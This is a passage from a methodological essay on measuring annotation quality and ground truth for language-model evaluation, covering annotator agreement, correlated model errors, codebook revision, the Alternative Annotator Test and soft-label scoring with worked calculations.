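GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 and Llama's by 0.35 without any change to the models. On the theme of community organisations providing health education, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

Part of the gain may be real. Keeping 20 themes in mind is hard, and a suggestion may remind annotators of one they would have missed. If so, the assisted labels are better, and the low scores against the unaided crowd understated the models' accuracy. But the way the suggestions were displayed also mattered. Without assistance, only 8% of the themes GPT-4 suggested were chosen by all five workers. This rose to about 30% when workers saw the suggestions as text, and to 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. Highlighting doesn't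 make a suggestion more correct, so the workers must have been deferring to the suggestions to some extent.

GPT-4's higher score isn't evidence that it is good at the task, because its suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against. A fairer test would score GPT-4 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions but had more time or training. Researchers could also show some annotators deliberately poor suggestions and count how many they accept.

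Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on the questions that checked their understanding. They took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 seconds without, though they also had to rate the suggestions. Crowd workers may be easier to influence than experts, and both models are now old. Newer models' labels may match an unaided crowd's more closely, but their suggestions may also be more persuasive.

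The same problem can arise without any people. Suppose a model writes the labels for a true-or-false test and gets 80% of them right. A second model that makes exactly the same mistakes is also right 80% of the time, yet it scores 100%. A third model is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the labeller's, and it scores only

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

The test puts the worse model 26 points ahead. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of a similar but milder effect, in which models acting as judges tend to favour replies from their own model family. The effect grows when the judge is also related to the model that produced the training data, which researchers call *preference leakage*. The earlier comparison of Claude assistants has this weakness because the judge was another Claude reward model.

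### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In the table above, Llama agreed with GPT-4 (0.62) much more than with the unaided crowd (0.44). Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could noise in the crowd's labels, since two careful labellers will agree with each other more than with a careless one. Questions with known answers are better for telling these explanations apart.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of results and 60% on another, about double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so as models improve, another model is less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

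*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap. When several models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. If each model were right only 70% of the time but their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always pick the right answer.

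Some of this overlap is due more to the questions than to the models, because a cleverly written wrong answer will tempt almost anyone, human or model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models chooses the same wrong answer with how often other models choose that answer to the same question. Only agreement beyond that level suggests that two models share a particular weakness. For someone using one model to check another's labels, though, the distinction makes little difference, because the check misses the error either way.

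Forecasting allows a rough comparison between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If the errors of three equally good forecasters have correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts leaves $(1 + 2\rho)/3$ of the error variance of a single forecaster. With $\rho = 0.77$, that is 85%, so the second and third models add little. With $\rho = 0.2$, it is 47%. The human figures come from other research and may involve easier or harder questions. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reason differently. The gap is large enough that people's errors are probably less correlated than the models' errors, but its exact size is uncertain.

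As noted earlier, pooled GPT-4 labels on AlpacaEval were about as accurate as three human votes. Replacing some of those labels with labels from other models would improve accuracy less than if the models' errors were independent, particularly if all the models share a habit such as preferring long replies.

### Readings that disappear

When people disagree for good reasons, a model's consistent labels can hide the disagreement, even if most people would accept those labels. On the ChaosNLI item described earlier, a quarter of the voters chose neutral instead of entailment. Five randomly chosen annotators would include at least one vote for neutral about 76% of the time ($1 - 0.75^5$), so their votes would often show a researcher that another reading existed. Labels from a model that gives the majority's answer every time would not show this.

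Chehbouni and colleagues raise this concern about tasks such as detecting hate speech, where researchers have proposed replacing human annotators with models. Models tend to agree with one another more than people do. That agreement makes their labels look better by the usual standards, but it may only mean that the labels represent fewer points of view. If the people who find a post hateful mostly belong to the group it attacks, their votes are hardly noise, even though they are in the minority.

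Suggestions from a model can have a similar effect on human annotators. In the New York conversations, unaided workers found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which moved data from the rarest personal motive to one of the more common ones. Schroeder and colleagues note that a health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels. Showing everyone the same suggestions also raises agreement between annotators, so a high alpha no longer indicates that they independently saw the same thing in the text.

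Human labels also lose minority readings if a dataset keeps only the majority label, so a model that reproduces the majority loses nothing more. On the political science tasks, models disagreed with one another more often on the texts that divided people, so labels from several models can preserve some signs of that disagreement. A developer can also ask a model to answer as a particular group would, but someone first has to know that the group exists and sees the matter differently.

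## Deciding whether a task has a ground truth worth measuring against

An accuracy score is only meaningful if the test labels record an answer that a labeller can get right or wrong. Low agreement casts doubt on this, but it can have several causes, each needing a different remedy. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. Four are familiar from the studies described earlier: annotators' mistakes, gaps in the instructions, unclear items and differing values. The fifth is using the wrong kind of annotator, for example a language model to label a dataset meant to record human preferences.

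Annotators can lose pay when managers mistake disagreement caused by the task for annotator error. In one study, managers treated low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from the task.

The eight steps below help to tell the causes apart. Many tasks won't need all of them.

### 1. Say what would make an answer wrong

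Before collecting votes, researchers should write down what would show that a label is wrong. If the answer is in a record, such as a blogger's stated gender, the gold labels can come from that record, even if people guess the answer badly. The task is prescriptive if a written rule determines the right label, and descriptive if the opinion of some population does. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to explicitly choose one and document the choice, because disagreement is a fault to trace in a prescriptive dataset but part of the result in a descriptive one.

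*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applies the distinction between prescriptive and descriptive datasets to hate speech. Researchers who want to support content moderation should write guidelines that spell out what counts as hate, because labels based on a loose definition would be hard for moderators to enforce. For a descriptive dataset, they might define hate loosely and leave the rest to the annotators, since labels made under strict guidelines would reveal little about what users find hateful.

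*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that prescriptive projects usually don't record which rule decided each item. It proposes having annotators note the guideline they relied on, which also helps to diagnose disagreement later. If two annotators cite different rules for the same item, the codebook should specify which rule takes priority. If they cite the same rule but choose different labels, the rule's wording or the item is unclear, or one of them made a mistake.

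If nobody can name anything that would make an answer wrong, the task has no accuracy to measure, though researchers can still survey what people think.

### 2. Collect independent votes on a random sample

At least three people should label the same items, perhaps 100, without talking to each other or seeing a model's suggestions. The items should be a random sample, since choosing difficult ones would make agreement look worse than it is. Researchers should report raw agreement, alpha and how common each label is, because raw agreement or alpha alone can mislead.

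With three annotators and yes-or-no labels, raw agreement also reveals how many items were unanimous. On a split item, one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. If $u$ is the share of unanimous items, raw agreement is

$$A = u + \frac{1-u}{3}$$

A raw agreement of 64% therefore means that the annotators were unanimous on only 46% of items.

Researchers customarily rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8, and reject the rest. Of the 14 political science tasks described earlier, only negative campaigning would reach 0.8, and only taxes and fiscal policy would fall between 0.667 and 0.8.

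There are good reasons not to let these thresholds decide. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes labels as reliable when annotators agree to a degree appropriate to the study's objectives, which vary. Harvey and colleagues found no consensus on what counts as good agreement. Some of their interviewees aimed for high agreement mainly because others expected it, even when they doubted it was the best sign of quality.

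The thresholds also don't account for how many votes go into each label. If yes and no are equally common, all items are equally hard, and errors are independent, alpha equals (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a single vote is right. At an alpha of 0.667, a single vote is right about 91% of the time. At an alpha of 0.4, a single vote is right about 82% of the time, but the majority of three votes is right about 91% of the time. Majority labels in a dataset that fails the lower threshold can therefore be as accurate as single votes in a dataset that passes it.

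With 100 texts, three annotators and a common category, an alpha of 0.64 has a sampling error of roughly 0.12 either way, so you can't tell from such a sample whether the true value is above or below 0.667.

Alpha measures *reliability*, or whether the labels would come out the same again, but not *validity*, or whether they capture what the researcher wanted to know. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that random errors are a problem of reliability and systematic errors one of validity. For example, annotators who all mistake length for quality are making a systematic error, but they can still reach a high alpha.

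### 3. Ask the same people again later

Having the same annotators label the same items again can show whether they disagree because of carelessness or because they hold different views. Annotators who make random slips will contradict their own earlier labels about as often as they contradict other people's, while annotators who hold different views will repeat their own labels and keep disagreeing with each other.

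This would be useful for preference votes like Alpaca's. The match rates on AlpacaEval imply that two voters agree on 61% to 66% of pairs, but they don't show whether the disagreements come from chance or taste. If voters also repeated their own choices only 61% to 66% of the time, the disagreements would be mostly random. If they repeated 90% of them, the disagreements would come mostly from taste or lasting habits, and collecting more votes would measure the voters' preferences more accurately without revealing a hidden right answer.

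In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators rescored 60 images each. Their first and second scores had a correlation of 0.788, while the scores of different annotators had a correlation of 0.673. In the measurement framework described at the beginning, this suggests a rough breakdown of the variation in scores:

| Source of variation | Calculation | Share |
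|---|---|---|
| How annotators in general see the image | 0.673 | 67% |
| Lasting differences between annotators | 0.788 − 0.673 | 12% |
| Changes from one occasion to the next | 1 − 0.788 | 21% |

About two-thirds of the disagreement between two annotators (21 of 33 points) is therefore inconsistency, and one-third is settled difference. This split is approximate because the correlations are based on ranks. The five annotators were also among the most active in the project, so others may have been less consistent.

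In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), disagreements about meaning seem to come more from stable differences between people than from individual inconsistency. People rated pairs of replies on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. Ratings from different people correlated at 0.69 for the replies' form, but only 0.45 for their meaning. However, average shifts and correlations can't be compared directly, and shifts will be small anyway if most ratings fall on one or two values.

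Annotators can also move towards each other. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores correlated with their own first scores. Much of the original disagreement was evidently not a settled difference of opinion. But many of the texts were selected because the first scores were far apart, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second attempt even if nobody has learned anything.

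Retests are rare, and Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers reporting one among more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language processing. Researchers also haven't agreed on how long to wait before retesting. Annotators may remember their answers if the second round comes too soon, and their understanding of the concept may have changed if it comes too late. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's warning that retests can increase carelessness, as tired annotators relax their standards. Mixing a few repeated items in with new ones should reduce this problem.

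### 4. Clarify the codebook and relabel

If annotators disagree because the rules leave cases open, better rules should reduce the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a task from Schub's 2022 study of the advice American officials gave during Cold War crises. Annotators decide whether a text is mainly about military matters or about the adversary's domestic politics and resolve. Many texts cover both.

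One of the researchers wrote a more detailed codebook, and all three relabelled the same 100 texts. Separate groups of crowd workers labelled 20 of the texts, with chance deciding which codebook each group received:

| Measure | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three researchers | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Alpha among crowd workers | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Disagreement among crowd workers (0 to 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.29 |
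| Crowd workers' agreement with the researchers | 60% | 66% |

Most of the recent language models also agreed more with the researchers, and several reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two weaker models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the revised codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that such models have trouble applying longer, more complex instructions.

The researchers' own improvement is hard to interpret. They had seen the texts before, and no comparison group relabelled them with the old codebook, so practice or memory could account for some of the improvement. The paper describes the revision as adding clearer definitions and rules, but the two codebooks it prints have the same definition and rules. They differ in four worked examples, two military and two political. Either these examples caused most of the improvement, or something other than the codebook contributed.

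The crowd experiment is better evidence because different people used each codebook, so practice can't explain the difference. Disagreement among the workers fell by more than chance would easily explain, but the rise in their agreement with the researchers was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment was also small, with only 10 workers using one codebook and 12 the other. Still, a few good examples may be an inexpensive way to make labels more consistent.

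Nakamura and colleagues analyzed many prompt versions and found that explicit classification rules raised agreement between models and people by about three percentage points. A definition of the concept or a summary of the study added less than one point. So a developer with little time should probably write rules and examples before background information.

A common objection to stricter rules is that they can raise agreement but reduce validity. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of counting keywords, which anyone can repeat exactly but which rarely captures the intended concept. A rule that labels every speech containing "thank" as emotive would bring alpha close to 1, but it would also label routine parliamentary courtesies as emotive. Telling annotators to answer "no" whenever they are unsure has a similar effect.

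One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described such a trade-off. Her team was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where speakers constantly interrupt each other. The researchers struggled to agree on whether to label an interrupted exchange once or three times, so they labelled longer stretches of text as a single unit. This raised agreement, but several references to a woman's sex life could now count as one. Hearing such a claim repeatedly may affect listeners more than hearing it once.

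Researchers can guard against drifting to a different concept by comparing the new labels with something outside the codebook. On Schub's task, the researchers' revised labels matched the original study's human labels about as often as they matched one another. That suggests the researchers hadn't drifted, although the worked examples came from Schub's own paper, which would have helped prevent drift.

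### 5. Let annotators exchange reasons

Some disagreement remains even with a better codebook because one annotator has noticed something that others missed. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) presents written rules as the remedy for unclear tasks and discussion as a remedy for other disagreements, but notes that whether discussion works depends on the task and the participants.

VariErr, the language inference study described earlier, used a written form of this. Its annotators withdrew some of their labels after reading one another's explanations, but much disagreement remained.

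Spoken discussion doesn't always produce high agreement either. Imamovic and colleagues describe a 2012 project by Read and Carroll, in which two annotators labelled evaluations in book reviews and discussed their disagreements halfway through. Their agreement on the type of evaluation averaged only 0.52 to 0.59 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. Without separate figures from before the discussion, we can't tell how much it helped.

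Discussion differs from *adjudication*, in which someone reviews the disputed labels and settles on a final one. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled 32 records of AI agents working on software. Adjudication covered 110 entries on which they differed and changed 17 of the primary labels. Many disputes were over whether to record something as "not observed" or "unknown", and a clearer codebook might have prevented them. Adjudication is a practical way to get one label per item, but it can't show whether the reviewers would have come to agree.

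A useful test of discussion needs private votes before and after, to distinguish people who were persuaded from people who gave in. It should also include at least two groups that discuss the same items separately. If both groups converge on the same answer, they have probably found something in the item, but if they converge on different answers, they have only built local conventions. In either case, the researcher should write the agreed reasons into the codebook and try it on new annotators. Nakamura and colleagues avoided discussion in their main study because it would have given the three researchers shared interpretations that weren't in the codebook.

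### 6. Compare crowd workers, experts and models

A researcher can check whether a task has a ground truth by having at least two experts label the items that crowd workers disagree on. If the experts agree, the task probably has answers that the crowd is missing, and the researcher should pay for expert labels. If the experts disagree over the same items, more expertise won't help.

Nakamura and colleagues recruited specialists, who agreed with one another far more than crowd workers did on the texts that were easy for the models. On the contested texts, the specialists agreed only 60% of the time, compared with 66% for the crowd workers, so their knowledge didn't resolve the unclear cases.

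Training can matter as much as expertise. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether items were stigmatising and all agreed on 62% of them. In the next round, a new annotator joined two experienced ones, and unanimous agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the others. At those rates, all three could have agreed on at most 58% of items (100 − 66.7 + 24.7), even if the newcomer had flagged every item that the others did.

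Researchers should check how often each annotator says "yes" before concluding that a task is subjective. If a new annotator labeling items for stigma says "yes" more often than the others, they may need training, or may have a broader and equally defensible idea of stigma. Reviewing a few disputed items together would help find out which.

A language model can be compared with the annotators in the same way. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or the left-out annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators.

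Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The test compares two hypotheses:

$$H_0:\ \rho^f_j \le \rho^h_j - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The researcher runs a paired t-test for each annotator and corrects for multiple related tests. If the model "wins" against at least half of the annotators, Calderon and colleagues consider it justified to use the model instead. Across ten datasets, closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 passed on eight.

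The allowance has a large effect. Suppose the model does better than an annotator on 12 out of 100 items, worse on 10 and equally well on 78. Then $\rho^f_j$ is 0.90 and $\rho^h_j$ is 0.88. Without an allowance, this lead is far too small to count as a win. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the model wins ($p \approx 0.006$). With the same allowance and 400 items, it could win even if it did worse on 12% of them and better on only 10%. Passing therefore shows only that the model isn't worse than people by more than the allowance.

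Calderon and colleagues assume that no gold labels are available, so their test compares the model only with other annotators. It can't detect an error that the model and the annotators share, such as favouring longer replies. It also can't reliably identify a model that is more accurate than the annotators. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on a task like guessing an author's gender, a model is right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. The model will match another annotator's label 56% of the time, compared with 52% for a person and 50% for a coin flip.

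Passing also doesn't show that the task has a ground truth. If every annotator flips a coin, a model that also flips coins will match the others as well as any person does. With 400 items and an allowance of 0.1, it would almost always pass. Researchers should therefore run this test only after the earlier steps have shown that the annotators agree on something.

### 7. See whether disagreement follows items or groups

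Disagreement may come from unclear items that divide everyone, or from groups of people who each have a clear but different answer. You can't tell these apart from overall agreement. Suppose that on every item, 90% of one group says "yes" and 90% of another, equally large group says "no". Two people from the same group will agree 82% of the time and two from different groups 18% of the time, so overall agreement is 50%, the same as for coin flips. The majority label will then depend on which group supplied more annotators.

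Letting annotators choose more than one label per item can give a first hint about whether a task has a ground truth. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could do this but chose only one label in 83% of their responses, so much of the variation was between people with clear judgements rather than within people who were torn. This doesn't show whether the people who agree have anything else in common.

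Researchers can test whether groups of annotators favour different answers by comparing agreement within and between groups they have reason to expect will differ. They must compare people on the same items. Among Nakamura and colleagues' crowd workers, education and news reading seemed related to agreement with three researchers until the analysis compared workers on the same task. The workers' disagreement was still linked to the models' disagreement within tasks, so it seems to depend more on the items than on these characteristics. But there were only about 11 workers per task, and the analysis didn't test whether groups of workers favoured different answers.

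### 8. Compare the noise with the difference to be detected

Even a task with right answers may be a poor test if its labels are too noisy or it has too few items. The researcher should first use the annotators' votes to estimate the ceiling that label noise puts on scores. If current models already score close to that ceiling, the test can't show further progress.

The researcher should then check whether the test has enough items. If two models give different answers on a share $f$ of the $n$ test items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about $\sqrt{f/n}$. Random errors in the test labels don't change $f$, but they shrink the gap. The following table assumes a true gap of 5 points and two models that differ on 20% of items:

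| Test labels that are right | Gap in measured scores | Items needed for the gap to be two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 points | 320 |
| 83% (majority of three preference votes) | 3.3 points | about 730 |
| 74% (one preference vote) | 2.4 points | about 1,400 |

These numbers are minimums, because the measured gap will fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. Mirror-image versions of the same pair count as one item.

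### Three tasks and four verdicts

The table shows how much the three researchers agreed on three of the political science tasks, and the ceiling for a test that uses their majority label. The lower end of each range applies if disagreement comes from texts on which people choose labels at random, and the upper end applies if all texts are equally hard. The ceilings, the counts of unanimous texts and the raw agreement for Schub's revised task are estimates derived from the published agreement figures.

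| Task | Alpha | Raw agreement | Unanimous texts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% | 98 of 100 | At least 99% |
| Schub's task, original codebook | 0.27 | 64% | 46 of 100 | 64–85% |
| Schub's task, revised codebook | 0.64 | about 82% | about 73 of 100 | 82–97% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% | 30 of 100 | Nothing to learn |

The first possible verdict is to use the gold labels, which is right for negative campaigning. The codebook defines an attack on an opponent, annotators split on only two messages, and the researchers disagreed with the original study's annotators no more than with one another. A retest or a long discussion would add little. But the alpha and raw agreement together imply that only about 5% of the labels were "yes", so the sample contains about five attacks, and a model that always answered "no" would score about 95%. Researchers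 should therefore report how many of the attacks a model finds and how many of its "yes" labels are right. They would need about 2,000 messages to include 100 attacks.

Schub's task with the original codebook gets the second verdict, which is to fix the instructions. A modest revision removed about half of the disagreement, so the original alpha of 0.27 didn't mean that the question was hopelessly subjective. Alpha for the revised labels is still below the customary threshold of 0.667. They are good enough to identify a poor model if the test uses the majority of three and reports the ceiling, but not to settle whether a model with 90% accuracy is better than one with 88%.

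The third verdict is to measure against a distribution of views. It applies when people understand the item, give the same answers when asked again and still disagree after hearing each other's reasons, particularly if answers differ by group. None of the three tasks has had the retest needed to reach this verdict. The clearest candidates are preference votes that depend on values, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to discipline a pet physically. Alpaca may belong here too, but its guideline mixes accuracy with personal taste, so its makers would first have to decide which they want to measure.

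The fourth verdict, not reporting accuracy, applies to emotive rhetoric as currently labelled. The three researchers all agreed on 30 speeches, and assigning the same labels at random would have produced agreement on about 32. One answer made up about 65% of the labels. If the labels are random, a model that always gives that answer will match the majority of three about 72% of the time, which could easily be mistaken for a good score.

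That verdict applies to the labels, not necessarily to the concept. The codebook lists "strong language without clear emotional appeal or intent" as borderline but doesn't specify how to label it, and it doesn't mention courtesies. On 20 speeches that included the ones easiest for the models, the models' alpha with the researchers averaged 0.23, so some speeches may be clearly emotive or clearly not. A revised codebook and a new random sample would be worth trying. If agreement still stayed near chance, more votes would only produce a more precise average of unrelated judgements.

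## Measuring when several answers are acceptable

When attentive annotators still disagree after rereading an item and hearing each other's reasons, a single gold label leaves out some of their answers. A developer can instead use all their votes as the target.

### The vote distribution as a target

Suppose ten people compare two chatbot replies, and six prefer A while four prefer B. The gold label is A, but a *soft label* keeps the whole distribution, 60% for A and 40% for B. *Cross-entropy* measures how well a predictor's probabilities fit that distribution:

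$$H(q, p) = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of votes for answer $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the predictor gives it. Lower scores are better. Another measure, the *Manhattan distance*, adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. The table compares a confident predictor, a hesitant one and a perfect one:

| Probability given to A | Choice | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
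|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | A | 100% | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 45% | B | 0% | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 60% | A | 100% | 0.67 | 0 |

The confident predictor scores higher on accuracy because it chooses the majority's reply, but the hesitant one does better on cross-entropy because its 45% is much closer to the actual 60%. A chatbot that can show only one reply will please more people by following the confident predictor, while the hesitant one is more informative for someone who wants to know how contested the pair is.

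Under cross-entropy, a perfect prediction scores zero only when the votes are unanimous. A perfect prediction can score 0.67 on an item with divided votes, which is worse than the 0.51 for giving the right answer only 60% on a unanimous item. Subtracting the lowest possible score for each item would correct this.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which fifteen teams predicted how annotators' votes were distributed. The organisers replaced cross-entropy, which earlier editions had used, with distances that are zero for a perfect match. For rating scales, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the number of steps the votes would have to move along the scale to match the prediction.

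| Task | Distance | Best score | Same distribution for every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.98 | 3.23 |
| Language inference | Manhattan, adapted for several labels | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Models can therefore partly predict how people will disagree, though the gain on irony was modest. The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's label and then pooled the predictions. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these systems, which put ten examples of an annotator's earlier labels into a language model's prompt.

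An annotator's past labels helped the language models more than demographic facts did. The winning team found that demographics made a negligible difference, although another team's smaller, fine-tuned model did improve when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

Systems struggled to predict individual annotators' labels when there were many annotators. The irony dataset has 506, and the best system got 28.9% of their labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. Systems did much better on paraphrase and language inference, where the same four people labelled everything and explained their labels. The best systems used those explanations, which can reveal the label, so these results may not carry over to items without explanations. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well models predict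 the labels of new annotators.

### How many votes this takes

A common objection to soft labels is that they need too many votes. For a single item, that is right. If 60% of a population prefers A, a random sample of five people will favour B 32% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the vote share to five percentage points takes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} = 96 \text{ votes}$$

At AlpacaFarm's 25 cents a vote, that costs $24 per item.

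Comparing two predictors over a whole test set takes fewer votes per item. Cross-entropy is an average over votes, so random variation in who voted cancels out across items. With enough items, you can rank the predictors correctly using one random vote per item.

The Manhattan distance doesn't have this advantage. Suppose 90% of people would call a type of post "not ironic", and each post gets five votes. About 59% of these posts will have unanimous "not ironic" votes by chance. A model that predicts the correct 90% will be 0.24 away from the recorded votes on average, while one that predicts 100% will be 0.20 away. With few votes, the measure can therefore give a better score to a model that ignores a minority of one in ten.

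Some of the distance is also unavoidable. If 60% of people favour one answer and five of them vote, even a correct prediction of 60/40 will be 0.33 away from their votes on average. The irony posts typically have about five votes, so a good part of the winning score of 0.42 may be sampling noise.

### Separating opinions from slips

Another objection is that a vote distribution counts careless votes as opinions. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou et al., 2021) addresses this by estimating each annotator's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question many times. Many crowdsourced datasets repeat some questions as attention checks, which shows how often people contradict themselves.

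A simple version of the calculation uses one flip rate $f$, the chance that a vote differs from the voter's primary label. Two votes by the same person then differ with probability $2f(1-f)$. If people contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions, $f$ is 10%. An observed vote share $v$ corresponds to a share of primary labels

$$s = \frac{v - f}{1 - 2f}$$

Correcting for slips turns a 9 to 1 split into $(0.9 - 0.1)/0.8 = 1$, or full agreement, so an occasional slip could explain the one dissenting vote. The same correction turns a 6 to 4 split into 62.5% to 37.5%, so slips explain hardly any of the disagreement. With only ten votes, chance also affects these estimates, and people may slip more often on hard items than on easy ones.

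Gordon and colleagues then compared a classifier's decisions with every annotator's primary label rather than with one gold label. They tested this on a well-known dataset of toxic comments, where models had reportedly reached a ROC AUC of 0.95. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. After the adjustment, even a classifier that predicted every aggregated label perfectly could reach only 0.73. The adjustment made little difference on traditional tasks such as recognising objects in pictures.

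The 0.73 reflects how much the annotators disagreed, so it doesn't depend on the 2021 classifiers, which are long out of date. A newer model that gives everyone the same answer faces the same limit on those labels.

The method removes random error but not systematic error. An annotator who misreads the codebook the same way every time has a stable primary label, so the method would count the misreading as a legitimate view even when a written rule determines the right answer.

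Gordon and colleagues also point out that even a perfect soft label doesn't determine what a system should do. A platform has to remove a comment or leave it up, and if users are split 60 to 40, either decision will displease at least 40% of them. Developers can use soft labels to see that disagreement before the system acts, and may then decide to change the product, for example by letting users set their own filters.

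### When one person accepts several answers

A vote distribution records one answer from each person, but a person may consider several answers acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call rating tasks where this happens *indeterminate*. They compare *forced choice*, in which raters must pick one option, with *response sets*, in which raters mark every option they find reasonable.

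Suppose 40% of raters think a comment can only be called toxic, 20% think it can only be called harmless, and 40% would accept either label. If everyone in the last group says "harmless" when forced to choose, "harmless" gets 60% of the votes and becomes the gold label, even though 80% of the raters would have accepted "toxic".

Suppose two language models judge the comment. The first interprets it exactly as the raters do but answers "toxic" whenever either label would be acceptable. Its usual answer is therefore "toxic", which doesn't match the gold label, so it gets no credit. The second matches the gold label because it never classifies anything as toxic. A developer who chooses by agreement with the gold label will pick the second judge, even though it interprets the comment less well.

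Collecting more forced-choice votes won't show whether raters found both labels acceptable. A 40 to 60 split looks the same whether the raters who said "harmless" would also have accepted the other label or considered "harmless" the only acceptable one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices are not enough to recover which labels they would have accepted, unless the options already cover every combination. For a yes-or-no task, a simple remedy is to add an option such as "could be either" and instruct raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable.

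To see how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models judge comments from Civil Comments. The dataset contains only forced choices, so they had to assume how many raters who didn't call a comment toxic would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each judge made the same decision to keep or remove a comment as the raters' response sets implied:

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by agreement with the majority label | Best of the five judges |
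|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Up to 20%, the judge that agreed most with the majority label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also the best judge. At 30%, Sonnet still agreed most, but Mistral Small was much better. The fall from 84% to 55% is a loss of about a third, and the paper's main result is a 34% loss. In the final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the largest loss is 31%.

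The size of the effect depends heavily on an assumption about the raters. Mistral Small made the right decision on only 6% of comments at an assumed share of 0%, and on all of them at 40%. This is roughly the pattern expected from a judge that calls nearly everything toxic, since it is right more often as more comments count as toxic. In the language inference study that let people choose several labels, they did so in only 17% of responses. Toxicity may be different, particularly because the Civil Comments data combine "not toxic" with "hard to say". Researchers could measure the share instead of assuming it by asking some raters to mark every acceptable label.

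Using response sets to choose a judge doesn't guarantee a better choice either. Mistral Small scored best on squared error over response sets even at an assumed share of 0%, where Sonnet was right ten times as often. No agreement measure was best throughout. It is probably safest to test judges on the decision they will have to make, such as which comments to remove.

Guerdan and colleagues also found in simulations that raters' random errors distorted the choice of judge less than forced choices did. Random errors hardly change the ranking of judges, as with noisy test labels in general. Forced choices affect some judges' scores more than others because judges can differ in how they choose between acceptable answers. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than anything else the researchers varied. One rating per item on a task whose options covered every combination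 was as useful as three on a task with missing options.

### Whose answer to use

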